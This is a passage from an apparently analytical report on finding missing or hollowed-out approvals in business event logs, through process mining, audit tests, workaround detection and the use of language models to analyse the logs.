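With the finest description, which has 668 states, the share is 1.65% at a threshold of 50 and 12.53% at a threshold of 1,000. Pal and Bhattacharya write in their abstract that the finer description "raises" the share from 1.65% to 12.53%, but only the threshold differs between those two figures. At a fixed threshold of 1,000, the finer description raises the share from 3.2% to 12.5%.

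The right threshold depends on the purpose. If people reject 10% of a certain kind of invoice, 50 examples give that rate to within about eight percentage points, and 1,000 give it to within about two. Dividing the invented firm's 1,700 human decisions among 668 states would leave an average of between two and three per state. A finer description can therefore make a test of approvals fairer but leave too few decisions in each state to carry it out.

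The agent that Pal and Bhattacharya simulated from the log used no language model. It learned from the earliest 80% of cases, then chose the most common next activity for each state in the remaining cases. It passed a step to a person if the state was rare, the next step was hard to predict or the value was high. With a medium setting for predictability, it matched the historical next step in 63.7% of the steps it handled itself. It got through only 16.1% of cases without a mismatch or help from a person.

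Matching past cases is a poor standard for a simulated agent when those cases may contain bypasses. If the log shows a payment without an approval, the agent gets credit for predicting the payment. Decision events missing from the log would do the same harm, because the agent would learn that skipping an approval is normal. Pal and Bhattacharya acknowledge that their test cannot replace evaluating a deployed system.

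### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A tool that scores invoices between companies would not normally count as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, including data protection law, can change that period.

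These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review reported that month that the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

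For most systems, Article 12 states the purpose of the logs but does not list the fields they must contain. Remote biometric identification is an exception, and its logs must identify the people who verified the result. Analysts need this kind of entry to study approvals.

In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) read more requirements into the Act, treating the system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags as mandatory fields. They also count logs that cannot be linked to a system version as a gap. Their list would help an analyst find automatic approvals and trace faulty outputs, but it omits when a person saw the output and which documents they opened. Their software looks for gaps in a firm's questionnaire answers, not in its logs, so it would miss a log that is less complete than the firm believes.

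Six months of logs can also be too short to show when a change happened. Suppose a bank starts using a credit-scoring tool in January and a customer asks in October whether loan officers stopped reading applications that winter. If the bank kept its logs only for the minimum period, those from January to March are gone. The Act's logging duties don't cover the months before January either, because the bank had no AI system then. A firm that wants a baseline has to preserve its older approval records before launch, as far as data protection law allows.

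## Decisions made outside the logged systems

Better logging inside a firm's systems doesn't help with steps taken outside them. The results of those steps often enter the log later, and the error this causes depends on the kind of step.

If a manager approves a purchase by telephone or chat but enters the approval only after the payment, a proper decision looks like a violation in the log. If a clerk checks suppliers against a private spreadsheet, the log contains the decision without the data behind it, so analysts using decision mining search for the rule in the wrong columns. If an employee copies a decision from a chatbot that the employer has not authorised, it is logged as the employee's own.

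### A twenty-minute review

Suppose a firm requires an analyst to review every new supplier's file. For one supplier, the log reads "reviewed by analyst, 20 minutes", with the result "acceptable". The analyst, Novak, opened the file at 10:00, pasted it into a chatbot through her private account and had a verdict by 10:03. She then answered emails until 10:19, copied the verdict into the review form and saved it at 10:20.

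This is a hollowed-out approval, but it passes most of the earlier tests. The review is at the right place in the trace, under a person's name, and took a plausible amount of time. Access records show that Novak opened the file, which she had to do to copy it into the chatbot. Her verdicts also vary with the contents of the files, because the chatbot reads them.

The override rate can make a reviewer who copies a chatbot look more independent than one who reads every file. Suppose Novak copies all her supplier ratings from a chatbot that disagrees with the firm's own tool on 8% of files. She then overrides the tool 8% of the time, while a colleague who reads every file overrides it 2% of the time. Planted errors may not reveal her copying either, because the chatbot may catch them.

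An analyst who read the file for 17 minutes and then asked a chatbot to correct the spelling would leave the same log entry.

### How common unsanctioned use is

Broad figures come from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), for which Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. The first row of the table covers all employees, and the others cover those who use AI at work:

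| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How often do you intentionally use AI at work? | At least every few months 58%, never 27% |
| How do you access the tools? | Free public tools 70%, employer's tools 42%, public tools the employee pays for 18% |
| How often have you used AI in ways that contravene policies? | At least rarely 44%, sometimes or more often 31% |
| How often have you avoided revealing your use? | At least rarely 61%, sometimes or more often 42% |
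| How often have you relied on AI output without evaluating it? | At least rarely 66%, sometimes or more often 42% |

Not all of the 70% who use free public tools are breaking a rule, since 41% of employees said their employer had no policy or guidance on generative AI. The 44% is a closer measure of unsanctioned use, and equals about 32% of all employees, including those who never use AI. But it also covers other breaches, such as uploading a confidential file to an approved tool, and people who broke the rules only rarely. Although the survey was anonymous, people may still have understated their misuse, according to the University of Melbourne and KPMG report. The answers date from 2024, so they are a weak guide to current levels.

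None of these questions measures how many decisions people hand to a chatbot. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists "operational decision support" among the reported uses of unsanctioned AI, alongside drafting, summarising and data analysis, but does not report what share of use it makes up.

Other sources give very different numbers. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) cites official figures from Singapore, where 28.5% of firms reported adopting AI, and notes that existing statistics do not capture the full costs of unofficial use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a security vendor that examined nearly 10,000 software developers' environments and found at least one MCP server in 50.8% of them. An MCP server is a program that gives an AI agent access to tools or data.

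These numbers disagree partly because some count firms, others people and others computers. In an office of 100 people with no official AI tool, 40 might secretly use a chatbot, 25 on work laptops and 15 on their own phones. The employer's records would show no AI use, monitoring software could find at most 25 users, and a survey could find up to 40, depending on how many admit it. Vendors also measure their own customers, who may differ from other firms, and have a commercial interest in finding a problem their products address.

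### Traces of a workaround in the log

Some off-system steps leave indirect signs. Outmazgin and Soffer, in *Business Process Workarounds*, define workarounds as cases where employees know the required procedure and intentionally depart from it. They concluded that process mining could detect four of the six types that employees had described in interviews: skipping steps, changing data after a decision, doing someone else's job, and doing the work by hand but reporting it later.

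The other two types look like legitimate cases. One is splitting a large purchase into several small ones to avoid an approval limit. The other is creating a fictitious record to track work that the system doesn't support. An analyst can count either type only after learning from staff what to look for.

Outmazgin and Soffer look for late reporting by finding an unusually long step followed directly by one too short to be real. In their example, a director's approval of a purchase request took more than 15 days, and the next two steps took less than a minute each. They think the purchase had probably gone ahead before the director formally approved it.

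They applied their rules to five processes at three organisations:

| Process | Cases | Skipped steps | Late reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase requests, academic organisation | 3,688 | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Purchase requests, manufacturer | 6,920 | 53.2% | 12.0% |
| Purchase orders, manufacturer | 4,211 | 6.8% | 12.6% |
| Purchase requests, medical importer | 21,289 | 75.3% | 68.1% |
| Purchase orders, medical importer | 5,217 | 11.9% | 4.1% |

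Outmazgin and Soffer report an average of 20.5% for late reporting, weighting each process equally. Across all 41,325 cases, the share is 39%, because the importer's purchase requests make up about half of the cases. Both figures count suspicious cases, not confirmed workarounds. Outmazgin and Soffer give no rate of false alarms or missed cases, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from a log what an employee intended.

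In automated workflows, the analyst should also limit the rule for late reporting to steps that people perform. Otherwise, it flags ordinary cases in which software completes the remaining steps within seconds of a slow approval. The rule would miss Novak's case because 20 minutes is a normal time for a review.

*Forging the LongSWORD* (Lohr, Bartelheimer and colleagues, 2024) draws on work with two industrial firms and adds two patterns that involve comparing cases. Such comparisons might help detect split purchases, since each request looks normal on its own.

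In *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues found 51 workarounds through observation and interviews at five Dutch healthcare organisations, then looked for eight of them in the records of a sixth. In one workaround, staff screened patients for malnutrition before formally admitting them. One patient arrived at 15:39, was screened at 15:48 and became an inpatient at 18:24. In others, nurses did the work on time but recorded it later.

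The study detected all eight workarounds, but the hospital's team had chosen ones that seemed feasible to find in the data, so the result does not imply a 100% detection rate for workarounds in general. It does show that an analyst who already knows about a workaround can often find a sign of it and count how often it occurs.

### Looking beyond the event log

**Task mining** software runs on an employee's computer, records clicks, keystrokes, window titles and sometimes screenshots, and groups them into tasks. In Novak's case, it could show her copying the file, switching to the chatbot, answering e-mails and pasting text into the form. This comes closest to reconstructing her decision, but it misses telephone calls, paper and anything on another device. A firm can protect privacy by recording only listed business applications, but the recording would then miss an unsanctioned chatbot.

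Network records could show that Novak's laptop connected to a chatbot at 10:02, but they would not normally show which file she pasted, because the connection is encrypted. Licence records cover only the accounts the firm pays for, so her private account would not appear.

AI agents are harder to identify than websites. Canale and Soulis point out that an agent may reach its model through an address it shares with unrelated services, or may run a model on the laptop and send no traffic outside it. An inventory of installed software can also miss an agent that is just a short script. Behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an agent, because ordinary programs also connect to remote services and run commands.

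One detector for Windows combines a program's behaviour with the identity of the service it contacts. In tests on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads, each repeated five times, it detected every agent in most of the runs. It wrongly flagged none of the ordinary programs built to behave like agents, while two simpler rules flagged them all. But a single scan caught an agent that ran intermittently only about one time in three. The detector scans once an hour, so a 20-minute session could easily fall between scans. It also never reads content, which protects employees but means it cannot link an agent to a particular supplier or invoice.

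E-mail and document searches are better at recovering approvals. The analyst can match a manager's "go ahead" message to a case if the message includes the invoice number. A document's edit history may show that a whole assessment was pasted in at once, although the text could have come from a template or a colleague rather than an AI tool. The analyst can't search private accounts or conversations.

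Observation and interviews can reveal steps that no system records. *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025) reports on two Australian hospitals, where researchers observed 91 shifts and interviewed nurses about how they gave medication. Some nurses denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers routinely saw. The study also cites earlier research in which nurses scanned a barcode on a sticker or sheet of paper instead of the patient's wristband, and a log of such a scan could look correct.

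Observation can also miss chatbot use, since Novak would be unlikely to paste a file into a forbidden chatbot with a researcher beside her. Interviews are useful for learning why people work around a system, but an employee who fears punishment has a good reason not to mention the chatbot.

### Closer monitoring can hide more

Each additional data source fills some gaps but also exposes more of what employees do, including their private messages and pauses. Whether a firm may lawfully record screens is a separate question. Monitoring can also make the evidence less reliable. An employee who learns that the firm records her screen can photograph a supplier file and ask a chatbot about it on her phone. The recording would show an open file and an idle keyboard, much as it would if she were reading carefully. If chatbot traffic falls after a firm introduces monitoring, the firm therefore can't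 assume that employees have stopped using chatbots.

Company bans on AI can also keep its use out of the logs. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), blind and low-vision software professionals described hidden AI use at companies that prohibited it. Some were unwilling to give up the productivity gain, which mattered especially to them because of their disability. One participant, who occasionally supervised other employees, had sometimes "turned a blind eye" to such use.

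In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, inappropriate use was most common among employees whose employers banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 33% where there was no policy. This doesn't prove that bans cause misuse, since a ban makes every use a breach and some employers may have introduced one in response to widespread misuse.

The invented firm could instead offer an approved chatbot inside the review form, so that the system logs each query as an event with the supplier's number. A field for analysts to state how they used AI would also help, as long as honest answers don't count against them. Some people would still use private tools, but the firm would get better records from everyone else without filming their screens.

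### Bounds instead of a path

When part of a decision is not logged, an analyst can still report what the evidence rules out. For Novak's review, the analyst can conclude only that she opened the file at 10:00 and saved a verdict at 10:20. How she reached the verdict is unknown, so a diagram of the case should show a gap between those two events. She may also have spent more than 20 minutes reading, because she could have read a printed copy the day before.

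For a group of reviews, the analyst can calculate bounds. Let N be the number of reviews, K the number with confirmed chatbot verdicts, and C the number in which a person confirmably made the judgement. Then

K/N ≤ share of chatbot verdicts ≤ (N − C)/N

Suppose the firm examines 200 supplier reviews. Analysts admit to copying a chatbot's verdict in 30, and colleagues who worked through the files with them confirm that the analysts reached the verdict themselves in another 50. The share of verdicts copied from a chatbot is therefore between 15% and 75%. Each further review the firm resolves narrows this range by half a percentage point.

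The estimate of 37.5% holds only if the 120 unresolved reviews resemble the 80 resolved ones. It could be far too low, because analysts who hide their chatbot use are likely to be among the unresolved cases.

A survey can provide further evidence without identifying anyone. The firm asks 100 employees whether they have copied a chatbot's verdict in the past month, and each tosses a coin in private before answering. Those who get heads say yes regardless, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 62 say yes, about 50 of those answers come from the coin, leaving 12 from the roughly 50 people who answered truthfully:

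(0.62 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 24%

No single "yes" incriminates anyone, but the coin adds so much noise that the share of employees who copy verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 43%. The share of affected reviews could be much higher than the share of employees if the few who copy verdicts handle most of the suppliers.

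## Use in financial audit

Auditors were searching event logs for missing approvals well before firms put AI tools into their workflows. External auditors give an opinion on a company's annual accounts, while internal auditors work for the company and also examine how efficiently it runs. *Process Mining for Financial Auditing* (Jans and Eulerich, 2022) explains why both care about approvals. External auditors have no time to trace every booking back to a real delivery, so they test the company's controls, the measures meant to keep false transactions out of the books. If no invoice can be paid without an order that a second person approved, they can put more trust in the accounts.

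An auditor can learn more from a log than from the signed document. In *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi give the example of an invoice for $120 that carries John's signature. The log shows that Mike entered it as $100 at 8:23 on 12 February, John raised it to $120 at 8:43, and John signed it a minute later. Mike had also given it a posting date of 10 February, two days before he entered it. The system records the times and user names automatically, so an employee who enters a false date in the form does not change them. The auditor cannot rely on these records if the employee can edit the log.

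### Five tests of a purchase

In a typical purchasing log, someone creates an order, a first approver signs it and a second releases it. The firm then records the goods and the invoice, and pays. Auditors run tests such as these:

| Test | What raises an exception | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment without release | The case has a payment but no release | The purchase falls under a contract that someone has already released |
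| Approval after payment | The first valid approval is later than the payment | Someone approved in time but recorded it late |
| Split orders | Several orders below the approval limit together exceed it | The firm buys small quantities every week |
| Change after sign-off | Someone changes the order after the last approval | The change corrected a delivery address |
| Segregation of duties | The same party performs two steps that the rules keep apart | A colleague was on leave and a manager agreed to an exception |

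Only the first two are simple rules about the steps of one case. To find split orders, the analyst has to compare cases. She groups the orders that one buyer placed with one supplier within, say, a week, and flags a group if every order is below the limit L but their total is not:

vᵢ < L for every order i, and Σvᵢ ≥ L

With a limit of €10,000, one buyer's orders to the same supplier for €4,000, €3,500 and €4,200 in the same week would raise an exception. The test would miss them if the buyer asked a colleague to place the third order. The analyst can catch this by grouping orders by supplier alone, but that will also flag many unrelated purchases.

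Changes after sign-off need a threshold, because firms don't want a new approval for every corrected address. Jans and colleagues use the example of requiring a new signature for any change of more than 2% in an order's value. They also describe how an employee could abuse such a margin by raising orders slightly after the last approval and taking a share of the excess from the supplier. Each increase would stay below the threshold, but on orders worth €2 million a year, increases of 1.9% would come to €38,000. The analyst should therefore also add up the small increases for each buyer and supplier.

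Segregation of duties is a rule over pairs of activities and the parties that perform them. Let F be the set of pairs that the firm wants to keep apart, such as releasing an order and confirming that the goods arrived. A case breaks the rule if it contains two events e₁ and e₂ for which

(activity(e₁), activity(e₂)) ∈ F and party(e₁) = party(e₂)

When a step happens more than once, the result of a separation-of-duties test depends on which events the software compares. Suppose Anna signs an order and Ben releases it. The price then changes, so Ben signs the new version and Anna releases it. Different people signed and released each version, but a test that compares every signature with every release will flag the order because Anna and Ben each did both steps.

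### A bank's purchasing log

In the best-known field study, *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014) analysed purchasing data that a large global bank's internal auditors had already examined by conventional methods. They found payments without approval and breaches of segregation of duties and of the bank's own procedures, which the internal auditors had missed. However, the researchers themselves judged which transactions were relevant to an audit, and those transactions did not necessarily cost the bank money.

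Vasarhelyi (2016), in *Audit Data Analytics and Process Mining*, presented interim counts from a log of 181,845 events in 26,185 cases, covering January 2007 to January 2008. His slides do not name the company, but it is probably the same bank, because they also show work by Jans and Alles in which one segregation-of-duties test has the same number of cases, 175.

| Exception | Cases | Variants |
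|---|---|---|
| No sign-off | 3,443 | 40 |
| No release | 3 | 3 |
| No goods receipt | 4,706 | 157 |
| Order changed without a later sign-off | 4,293 | 544 |
| Order changed without a later release | 1,547 | 494 |
| Payment before release | 3 | 2 |
| Same person signed and released | 473 | 138 |
| Same person released the order and recorded the goods | 175 | 12 |

The slides classify variants with missing or misplaced steps as "unacceptable", but they don't count the cases that proved harmless, and there may have been many. In *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, Jans and colleagues studied 10,000 order lines at a European financial services firm, and 3,066 of them had no goods receipt. The firm's system required a receipt only if a flag on the order was switched on, so a rule requiring one every time would have marked nearly a third of the order lines as violations, including those the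 system allowed. Staff could also skip the signature under certain conditions. But the employee controlled the goods receipt flag, so someone who wanted to pay for goods that never arrived could have switched off the receipt requirement.

The same study found 21 cases in which the same person had released the order and recorded the goods. The firm had a rule against this but had not set up its system to enforce it. In every pair of signature and release, two different people had performed the two steps. This second result is hard to reconcile with the 473 cases in the slides if the two studies used similar data and the same rule. The 473 cases have 138 variants, so many probably had complicated histories, and repeated approvals like Anna and Ben's could explain some of the difference.

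*Process Mining of Event Logs* (Chiu and Jans, 2019) examined a complete log of purchasing at a large European bank. Besides checking process variants and segregation of duties, it looked for employees involved in several possible violations, weekend work and cases that took unusually long. *Process Mining in the Finance Domain* described an invoice process in which several employees could both check goods and confirm the invoices for them. The resulting risk of wrong payments had gone unnoticed, and management corrected the access rights. *A Case Study on the Application of Process Mining* (Stephan, Lahann and Fettke, 2021) combined process mining with tests of general ledger bookings and found anomalies that traditional analysis could not trace.

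Jans, Depaire and Vanhoof also found more control issues at a large multinational financial institution than a traditional audit had. This may not be independent confirmation, because a small circle of researchers wrote most of these papers, and several may describe the same company. The papers are good evidence that the tests can find violations that auditors have missed, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

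### What a sample of 25 or 60 would find

Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2013), in *The case for process mining in auditing*, put the analysis of the whole population first among its advantages. An auditor who tests a control by hand may look at 25 or 60 transactions. As with an agent's rare paths, the chance that n random cases include at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of cases that break the rule. For the log in Vasarhelyi's slides, this gives:

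| Exception | Share of cases | Chance of seeing one in 25 | Chance of seeing one in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign-off | 13.1% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Same person released the order and recorded the goods | 0.67% | 15% | 33% |
| No release | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Samples of this size can reveal that a control has broken down, but they often miss rare violations. An auditor who finds no violation in 60 cases can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 4.9%, which in this log could mean up to about 1,270 violations. With 25 cases, the limit is 11.3%.

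Testing every case also covers the whole year. Jans and colleagues point out in their paper on internal auditing that a firm can change its ERP settings, so a control that works on the day of the test may have been off in March. A violation in March would still be in the log.

The one advantage of the sample is that an auditor who draws 60 purchases can read the contracts and ask the approvers what they checked, while the software processes only the rows of the event log. A purchase with a forged delivery note or an approval given without thought can pass all five tests. It therefore makes sense to run the tests on every case and read the documents for some of those that pass.

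### More exceptions than anyone can check

Vasarhelyi's full results also cover repeated steps and other errors of order, and contain 19,471 exceptions in total. A purchase that breaks several rules counts several times. Even so, if each exception took 15 minutes to check, one auditor would need nearly three years to check them all.

The main objection to testing everything is that it can produce too many false alarms. Jans and Hosseinpour (2018), in *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, call this problem "alarm floods" and warn that it can paralyse an internal audit department. At a BPM Conference session, Jans said that auditors then have to return to sampling or find a partly automatic way to sort the deviations.

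**Ranking** puts the riskiest cases first. The simplest way is to rank by amount of money, which many activity logs leave out. In Jans and Hosseinpour's teaching example, an order for 12,000 has every approval but an invoice for 120,052, while another invoice, for 67, has no order. A test of the steps alone finds only the invoice for 67. *Exploring new audit evidence* (Chiu, 2018) combines transaction values with risk scores in a framework tried on a non-profit organisation's log. *Validating Process Mining* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues) also bases its ranking on the auditor's own risk assessment.

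However, ranking by value would put split orders near the bottom, since each one is small by design. The auditor should rank each set of split orders by its combined value, and draw a random sample from the low-ranked exceptions to check for problems missed by the ranking.

Grouping by cause can shorten the list much more. According to Vasarhelyi's slides, three people account for all 175 cases in which the same person released an order and recorded the goods, and an auditor can talk to three people in a day. If the cause is a missing setting, as it was for the 21 cases at the European firm, correcting it also prevents future violations. The 3,443 missing signatures fall into 40 variants, few enough to examine. The 4,293 orders changed without a later signature fall into 544 variants, about eight cases each, so grouping them by path helps much less. Grouping by buyer or by the field that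 changed might work better.

Werner and his co-authors look for causes statistically. Their software searches all recorded transactions for signs that a control was absent, then identifies systematic weaknesses using factor analysis, which finds variables that tend to vary together. Auditors still have to explain any group of exceptions it finds. Exceptions may cluster at one office because staff there ignore the rule, or because its approvals are on paper.

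A third response is to let software learn from the auditor. Jans and Hosseinpour describe a method by Li and colleagues that gives each exception a suspicion score. Auditors classify the highest-scoring cases as normal, erroneous or fraudulent, and the method uses their answers to adjust the scores. In Jans and Hosseinpour's framework, a classifier labels cases "OK" or "Not OK" but can leave some undecided, and the auditor's judgements become new training examples. *Integrating process mining and machine learning for advanced internal control evaluation* (Duan, Vasarhelyi and Codesso, 2025) also combines the two techniques.

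Jans and Hosseinpour's framework is a proposal, with no measurements of how much time it would save auditors. It also depends on the quality of the labels. If an auditor accepts "the manager agreed by phone" without asking for proof, the classifier will learn to filter out such cases, and next year's auditor won't see them. Fluxicon's *Process Mining Cafe 34 Recording* (2024) lists a 2024 paper by Hosseinpour and Jans on how auditors sort deviations.

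Jans and Hosseinpour object that sampling the exceptions undermines the strength of testing everything. This is true if the aim is to find every violation, but a sample can still supply the number missing from the slides. If an auditor checked 60 of the 3,443 missing signatures at random and found good reasons for 54, then probably between roughly 80% and 96% of all 3,443 would be harmless. The auditor could then report that between about 140 and 690 purchases remained a concern.

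### When software prepares and approves

The segregation-of-duties test treats two user names as two parties. One person can have two logins, so this was never quite safe, and AI agents make it much easier to pass the test without real separation. A test limited to human accounts, like the one Porter and colleagues ran on the BPI Challenge log, would not examine these cases.

| Arrangement | User names | Record that reveals the link |
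|---|---|---|
| One agent prepares and approves a payment under two logins | Different | Identifier of the agent and of its run |
| Two agents run the same model | Different | Model and version |
| An employee's agent prepares the payment and the employee approves it | Different | Person for whom the agent acts |
| One administrator controls both agents | Different | Who could change each agent's instructions and permissions |

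The log must therefore record these identities as they stood at the time of each event. In the formula, party(e) becomes a set of identities instead of a single name, and the test raises an exception if the sets for the two events overlap.

Some overlaps are more serious than others. If one agent does both steps, nobody else has checked its work. Two agents running the same model have separate instructions and perhaps different data, but they may miss the same errors. Suppose the preparing agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 invoices. A reviewer who catches 90% of them would leave 20. If the reviewing agent runs the same model and catches only 20%, 160 remain. The firm can measure the reviewing agent's catch rate by planting errors, as it would for human approvers. Using a second model may help, but different models can also make the same mistakes.

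The administrator matters more for fraud than for error, because someone who can edit both agents' instructions could tell one to prepare a false invoice and the other to approve it. The log would not show the administrator as the resource of either event, so the auditor needs the history of changes to the agents' settings as well as the log of payments.

Auditors often test an automatic control only once or a few times, on the grounds that unchanged software treats every case alike. This is reasonable for a fixed rule that blocks payments over a limit, but less so for an AI agent, which can treat identical invoices differently. One correct refusal by an agent is weak evidence that it will handle the next invoice correctly.

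### Audit standards on electronic evidence

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, adopted amendments on technology-assisted analysis in June 2024. They apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies the 2026 accounts are the first covered. Auditors who use criteria to select items for further investigation when testing the figures in the accounts must consider whether those items indicate a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls, even if the list is long.

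The amendments also cover electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on to its auditor, such as a bank statement. The auditor has to understand where it came from and how the company handled it, and to test either the information or the controls over it. An event log usually comes from the company's own systems. Under the PCAOB's standard on evidence, the auditor should test the accuracy and completeness of such internal information, or the controls over them.

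Outside the United States, many countries use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, has applied to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2009 and likewise requires evidence, where necessary, that information from the company is accurate and complete. In October 2022 the board proposed a revision that would have required auditors to also consider whether information is authentic, credible and free from bias. It later merged this work into a wider project on evidence and responses to risk, so the 2022 text did not take effect. The board's standard on risk assessment, ISA 315 (Revised 2019), applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2021 and requires auditors to understand the company's internal controls. Jans and Eulerich treat checks on approvals in the purchasing process as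 part of that understanding.

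## Language models as analysts of event logs

Most of the tests described so far need someone who can program or write queries. Vendors such as Celonis, SAP Signavio and Apromore now offer assistants that accept questions in plain language, so an auditor can ask whether the firm paid any invoice without approval. A large language model produces the answer, and the answer's reliability depends on how the model gets its information from the log. *PM-LLM-Benchmark* (Berti, Kourani and van der Aalst, 2024) distinguishes three ways. The model can read a text summary of the log, write a query for a database to run, or combine the two and generate the questions itself.

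### Reading a summary

A large log does not fit into a prompt. The BPI Challenge 2019 log has about 1.6 million events, which would take about 32 million tokens (word fragments) at 20 per event. Software therefore reduces the log first, usually to a list of variants with their counts or to the arrows of a directly-follows graph. Berti and colleagues kept every prompt in their benchmark below 8,000 characters, which is enough for perhaps 50 variants of 12 steps each.

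Suppose the invented firm's software lists only the two commonest variants:

- Register → Score → Decide → Pay: 1,705 invoices
- Register → Score → Decide: 195 invoices

The analyst asks whether every invoice was approved before payment. The model answers yes, which is a fair reading of these two lines but wrong, because the summary leaves out the 100 invoices that went straight from scoring to payment. The summary also omits the resource, so the tool's 200 automatic approvals look like decisions by people.

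A better model would get the same two lines. Adding "2 of 3 variants, 1,900 of 2,000 invoices" to the summary would help more, because the model could then warn that the summary omits the other 100 invoices. The risk of missing rare variants grows with the size of the log. In the purchasing log from Vasarhelyi's slides, the three purchases without a release each had their own variant, so a list sorted by frequency would put them at the bottom.

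A language model can give a wrong answer even when it has a complete summary, if it relies on its general knowledge instead. Kourani, Antonov and colleagues tested this in *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) by describing four business processes in their usual order, in reverse and with the activities shuffled. They asked ten language models to turn the descriptions into process models, and software scored the results against the correct versions on a scale from 0 to 1.

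OpenAI's o3 was given a description of a booking process in reverse, and the process model it produced scored 0.45 for similarity to the usual process but 0.19 for similarity to the one described. On a reversed complaints process, it followed the description perfectly. Telling o3 to ignore its background knowledge raised the average similarity of its process models to the correct ones from 0.42 to 0.61 across all the descriptions, but the same instruction barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may do better. But approval before payment is so standard in business that a model might add an approval that is missing from the log.

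A summary can also omit a great deal without the explanation seeming much worse. van Oerle, Bemthuis and Bukhsh (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction*, used five simulated factory logs of 244,000 to 346,000 events. They discovered process models from the first part of each log and had Llama 3.3-70B, a model from Meta, explain them, identify bottlenecks and suggest improvements. A second copy of Llama graded the explanations from 1 to 10, using the process model of the full log as its reference:

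| Events used | Average grade |
|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 6.9 |
| First 10,000 | 7.0 |
| First 100,000 | 7.9 |
| All | 8.0 |

Using about 0.3% of the events therefore lowered the grade by only one point. Van Oerle and colleagues treat the grades as comparative and warn that the first events of a log may not include rare or late variants. At the invented firm, the first 1,000 events would cover less than two weeks. If people began skipping approvals in the sixth week, an explanation based on those events would miss the change and might still get a respectable grade.

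Errors can enter even earlier if a language model builds the log, for instance by turning approval e-mails into events. *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs* (Seeth, Tavares and Schuster, 2026) found that small models extracted events far better after training on examples than with prompting alone. The texts in the study were synthetic reports that larger models had written from real logs, and real e-mails are likely to be messier. An approval extracted this way needs the same "derived" mark as one an analyst reconstructs from a comment.

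### Writing a query

In the second approach, the model needs only the names of the columns and some information about their contents. It writes a query, and the database applies it to every row. For the question about approvals, the model might write this in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```sql
SELECT p.case_id
FROM log p
WHERE p.activity = 'Pay'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM log d
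    WHERE d.case_id = p.case_id
      AND d.activity = 'Decide'
      AND d.result = 'approved'
      AND d.timestamp < p.timestamp
      AND d.resource IN (SELECT account FROM people)
  );
```

The query lists each paid invoice for which the log has no earlier approval by a person. It returns 300 invoice numbers, for the 100 invoices without a decision and the 200 that the tool approved. Without the line about the resource, it returns only the 100 without a decision. Anyone with the same log and list of staff accounts can rerun the query, get the same invoice numbers and look them up.

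The query may still be wrong. Suppose the model instead matches each payment to its decision and keeps the cases where a person did not make the decision. This returns 200 invoices, because invoices without a decision have no match and are dropped. The database gives no error, and 200 is a believable answer.

A test log with four invoices catches this mistake. A person approved the first before payment, the tool approved the second, the third has no decision, and a person approved the fourth after payment. The correct query lists the last three, while the faulty one lists only the second.

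The model also can't infer local conventions, such as a second name for the approval step. Berti and colleagues cite earlier work in which even advanced models needed information about process mining and the particular database to translate questions into SQL.

### Agents that plan the analysis

An agent can break a broad question into steps, write code for each, read the results and compile a report. *PMAx* (Antonov, Kourani and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that divides this work between two agents. The "Engineer" receives the log's column names, column types and sample values, and writes Python code that runs on the user's computer. The "Analyst" writes the report from the results, without seeing the code.

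This avoids sending the whole log to an outside provider, although some data still leaves the firm if the model runs elsewhere. The first agent receives sample values. The second receives small tables in full but only statistics for larger ones, so it may get the number of invoices in a list, such as 300, without the invoices themselves.

PMAx checks the code for forbidden operations before running it and sends any error message back to the agent so that it can correct the code. Neither step would catch the faulty query that returned 200 invoices, because the query contains no forbidden operations and runs without errors.

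PMAx's ready-made functions for conformance checking return fitness and two other overall scores, but they don't list the deviating cases. The invented quarter had a fitness of 0.993 against the written procedure, so an agent that relied on this figure might report near-perfect compliance. The agent can write its own code to find the 100 bypasses, but only if it decides to look for them.

Antonov and colleagues tried PMAx with GPT-5.4 on a real log of loan applications from a Dutch financial institution. They asked it five questions about the typical workflow, total processing times, waiting times, the effect of requests for information, and whether customers with several offers were more likely to accept one. They checked the generated code by hand and found it correct every time. They judged the reports accurate but occasionally verbose, and gave no numerical score.

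This evidence is encouraging but very limited. The developers graded their own system, and five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. None of the questions was about whether a required step was missing.

### What the benchmarks measure

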